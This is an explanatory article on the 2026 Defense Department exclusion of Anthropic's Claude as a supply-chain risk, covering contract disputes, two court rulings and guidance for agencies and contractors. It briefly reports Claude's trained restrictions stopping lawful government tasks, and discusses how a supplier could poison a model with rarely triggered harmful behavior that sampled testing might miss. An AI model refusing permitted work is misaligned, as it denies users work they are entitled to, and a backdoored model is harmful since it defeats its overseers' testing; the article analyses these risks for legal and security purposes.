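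The approval should have mattered more in unclassified work, where Anthropic had competition. Built In reports that the department negotiated with all four companies over offering their models in unclassified settings. Talks with Anthropic about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, started in the fall of 2025. They stalled over the Usage Policy because the department wanted Claude for "all lawful uses" and Anthropic would not give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

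## How a cleared model was excluded from Defense Department work in 2026

Procurement law lets the Defense Department exclude a supplier even if the supplier's product has security approval. The department used its authority to do so against Anthropic in March 2026, a little over nine months after AWS announced Claude's approval at Impact Levels 4 and 5. Its stated reasons concerned Anthropic's contract terms and the company's influence over its own models, not the security of GovCloud.

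### From a contract clause to a government-wide ban

The GenAI.mil talks had stalled over a demand to allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended that demand to the whole industry by ordering an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model might pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

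Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both bans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic also believed that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

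On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Otherwise the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats fit together badly, because a company can hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, and the government acted over the next week:

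- On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department.
- A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
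- On March 3, Hegseth signed the formal determination, which relied on two different statutes. Anthropic received notice the next day.
- The department's chief information officer then ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts with defense companies.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates the removal memorandum to March 5, but the news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives March 6. The 180 days ended at the start of September, counting from either date.

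Even then, the negotiations had not quite ended. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Anthropic about its latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security in the memorandum justifying the designation.

### Could the military rely on Claude?

A commander who builds Claude into an intelligence or weapons system has to know that it will work when needed. In the department's view, Anthropic's terms made this uncertain, because someone might have to decide during an operation whether a lawful task fell under one of the bans. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If true, this is the department's best evidence, since few militaries would accept such an arrangement in combat.

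The department also worried about restrictions built into the model. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling on part of Anthropic's challenge, Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic blocks Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and trains it to follow a "constitution" of general principles. Such restrictions had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

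Outside the government, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic answered that the two disputed bans exist only in the contract. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The bans were already in force when the department used Claude Gov, cleared Anthropic for Top Secret projects and signed the July 2025 agreement.

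The two courts interpreted one incident differently. During a military operation overseas, an Anthropic executive commented on the use of Claude to a software vendor that supported the department. In the appeals court's view, this was a dispute over whether the contract barred that use, and it left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. Lin pointed out that the government's evidence did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the task or something else. Amodei had also told the department before the February 27 orders that Anthropic had no objection. The incident is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere, though it may have been enough to worry a military customer.

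### What Anthropic can do to a deployed model

Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during combat. Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, described in a declaration how deployment works, and the government offered no evidence against that account.

Anthropic gives the finished model to the department or to one of its main contractors. Cloud providers and the department then test it before anyone approves it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with baselines and human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests but does not run or supervise these tests.

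Once deployed, the model does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and cannot see the department's prompts. Anthropic also cannot send a small update, so it has to train a replacement model. The department decides when to deploy the replacement, after another round of testing.

The government then dropped its argument that Anthropic could sabotage Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future model by building in harmful behavior that is hard to detect. Lin replied that the government had offered no evidence that its testing would miss such behavior, and that many other technology suppliers could try the same thing.

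That reply is good but incomplete, because testers can try only a sample of possible prompts, and a model built to misbehave in rare circumstances might pass. This is a reason for caution with every supplier of large language models. It would justify singling out Anthropic only if there were some reason to think Anthropic would build such a model, and Lin found none.

FedRAMP and impact-level reviews address only some of these worries.

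| Concern | Do the security reviews address it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder or a cloud employee reads prompts or tampers with the stored model | Yes, with access controls, encryption, monitoring and staff vetting |
| Anthropic changes or stops a running model | Largely, because the same controls limit who can get into the system |
| Anthropic delivers a model with harmful behavior trained into it | Hardly. Controls can protect a model from tampering after delivery, but they do not reveal what its training put there |
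| Claude refuses a lawful task | No |
| The contract forbids a lawful task | No |

The department could therefore accept every finding in Bedrock's security review and still object to Claude. The government abandoned the department's original claim, that Anthropic might access a live system. Of the department's claims, that was the closest to what such reviews examine.

### Two statutes and two rulings

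Hegseth's March 3 determination cited two laws with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A provision Congress enacted after raising concerns in 2010 about attacks on military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
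| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Reach | National security systems | Covered information technology more generally |
| Notice | To Congress | To the supplier beforehand, with a chance to respond, unless the need is urgent |
| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit only |
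| Ruling | Struck down, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

Section 3252 covers only national security systems, a limit that section 4713 doesn't have. Much of the controlled unclassified information (CUI) at IL4 and IL5 has nothing to do with those systems, so a designation under section 3252 alone would not have affected a good deal of GovCloud work.

Lin struck down the section 3252 designation on several grounds. The law targets covert acts such as hidden malicious code, but Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Hegseth also skipped required steps. The department never explained to Congress which milder measures it had considered, and its risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

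Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. These findings also applied to the president's ban. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order against "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded presidential powers. Lin also ruled for five departments and agencies, including Veterans Affairs and NASA, on a narrower claim about unauthorized agency sanctions, because the evidence did not show that their actions were final. Lin did not question the Defense Department's freedom to choose another AI supplier.

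The appeals court reached the opposite result under section 4713. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains the majority's reasoning. Katsas and Rao read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. On this reading, neither word requires a bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

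Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. Henderson relied on the law's wording and its history in Congress, and read it as a defense against "nefarious actors" who use deception. Henderson warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits on its product would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation whenever the department found those limits unreasonable. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an online case summary, wrongly describes Henderson as placing Anthropic within the definition.

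Henderson's reading seems to better fit a definition that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. The majority's reading is supported by Congress's use of "any person" in 2018, where the older law has "an adversary". Even under the majority's reading, an agency head must determine that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available.

The conflict between the courts comes only partly from the wording of the two laws. Katsas found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion, and that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supports AI regulation. Lin looked at much the same events and found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic and that no urgency excused the lack of advance notice.

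Both rulings can stand for now because they concern separate legal actions. The 2018 law bars other courts from reviewing an exclusion under section 4713, so Lin could not have lifted that exclusion.

The section 4713 exclusion also stayed in force throughout the litigation. Lin blocked the other measures with a preliminary injunction on March 26. On April 8, however, the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges gave more weight to the department's control over AI during an active military conflict than to one company's financial losses.

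### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with precedent and with Lin's ruling. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warned that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the department's demands.

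Two writers at Lawfare, a website about national security law, gave reasons the ruling might not last. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements describe a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counted three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch, and predicted that the full court would probably rehear this one. Three cases are a small sample, though, and the full court could rehear the case and still reach the same result.

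The request still appeared to be pending on November 20. The government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is not clear whether the government has also appealed Lin's August decision.

### Who can use Claude in GovCloud

AWS's listings do not reflect the exclusion. Claude models were still on AWS's FedRAMP High list two months after it, and AWS kept adding new ones to GovCloud that summer. Neither AWS nor FedRAMP appears to have withdrawn a Claude approval because of the dispute, and they had no obvious reason to, since the exclusion restricts the department's purchasing and does not concern how well Bedrock protects data.

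The department's own catalogs may differ from AWS's site, because its removal memorandum told components to take Anthropic's products off various lists and marketplaces they use to buy technology. An office should not treat an IL4 or IL5 mark on AWS's site as permission to use Claude.

**Civilian agencies** may use Claude, as far as these rulings go. Lin struck down the government's implementation of the president's ban, and the Defense Department's exclusion applies only to its own systems and contracts. An agency still needs an approved model and its own authorization to operate (ATO), and it may choose a competitor for ordinary reasons. Section 4713 also covers civilian agencies, so the head of one could try to exclude Anthropic from that agency's contracts. The September ruling would make such a decision easier to defend. Lin's separate injunction order sets the exact terms of the relief.

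Defense Department offices should assume that they may not use Claude, even for unclassified work in GovCloud. An office that handles controlled unclassified information meets the technical requirements if it has an approved model and a finished security plan, but its authorizing official cannot override the secretary's exclusion by granting an authorization to operate. An office that already runs Claude has to plan for its removal, since the original deadline has passed.

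The department may not have applied the exclusion evenly. Lin cited April news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but government lawyers later argued to Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated. Neither point justifies an ordinary office using Claude without the department's written approval.

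Contractors have to separate their defense work from their other work. Section 4713 lets the department bar subcontracts that use an excluded supplier for department work, and the removal memorandum extends the ban to all defense contracts. A company should therefore not use Claude in GovCloud to analyze documents or write software for a Defense Department contract, even if it buys Claude through AWS and has no contract with Anthropic.

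The same company may use Claude for a civilian agency or for its private customers. Hegseth's February order would have forbidden that, but Lin struck it down, and the government no longer defends it. Some contractors may still decide that Claude is not worth the trouble. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. The rulings do not require this, but Lin noted that the department could quietly decline to give future contracts to companies that work with Anthropic.

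The exclusion is harder to apply to products sold to both civilian and defense agencies, such as a program that a contractor wrote partly with Claude and sells to the Department of Agriculture and the Army. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contain Claude-assisted work. The rules under section 3252 exempt equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract, but Lin struck down the designation under that section, so the exemption is little help against an exclusion under section 4713. The contractor should ask the Army's contracting officer for a written answer before delivering the program. For new work, a separate GovCloud account for defense projects, with Claude turned off, would be safer.
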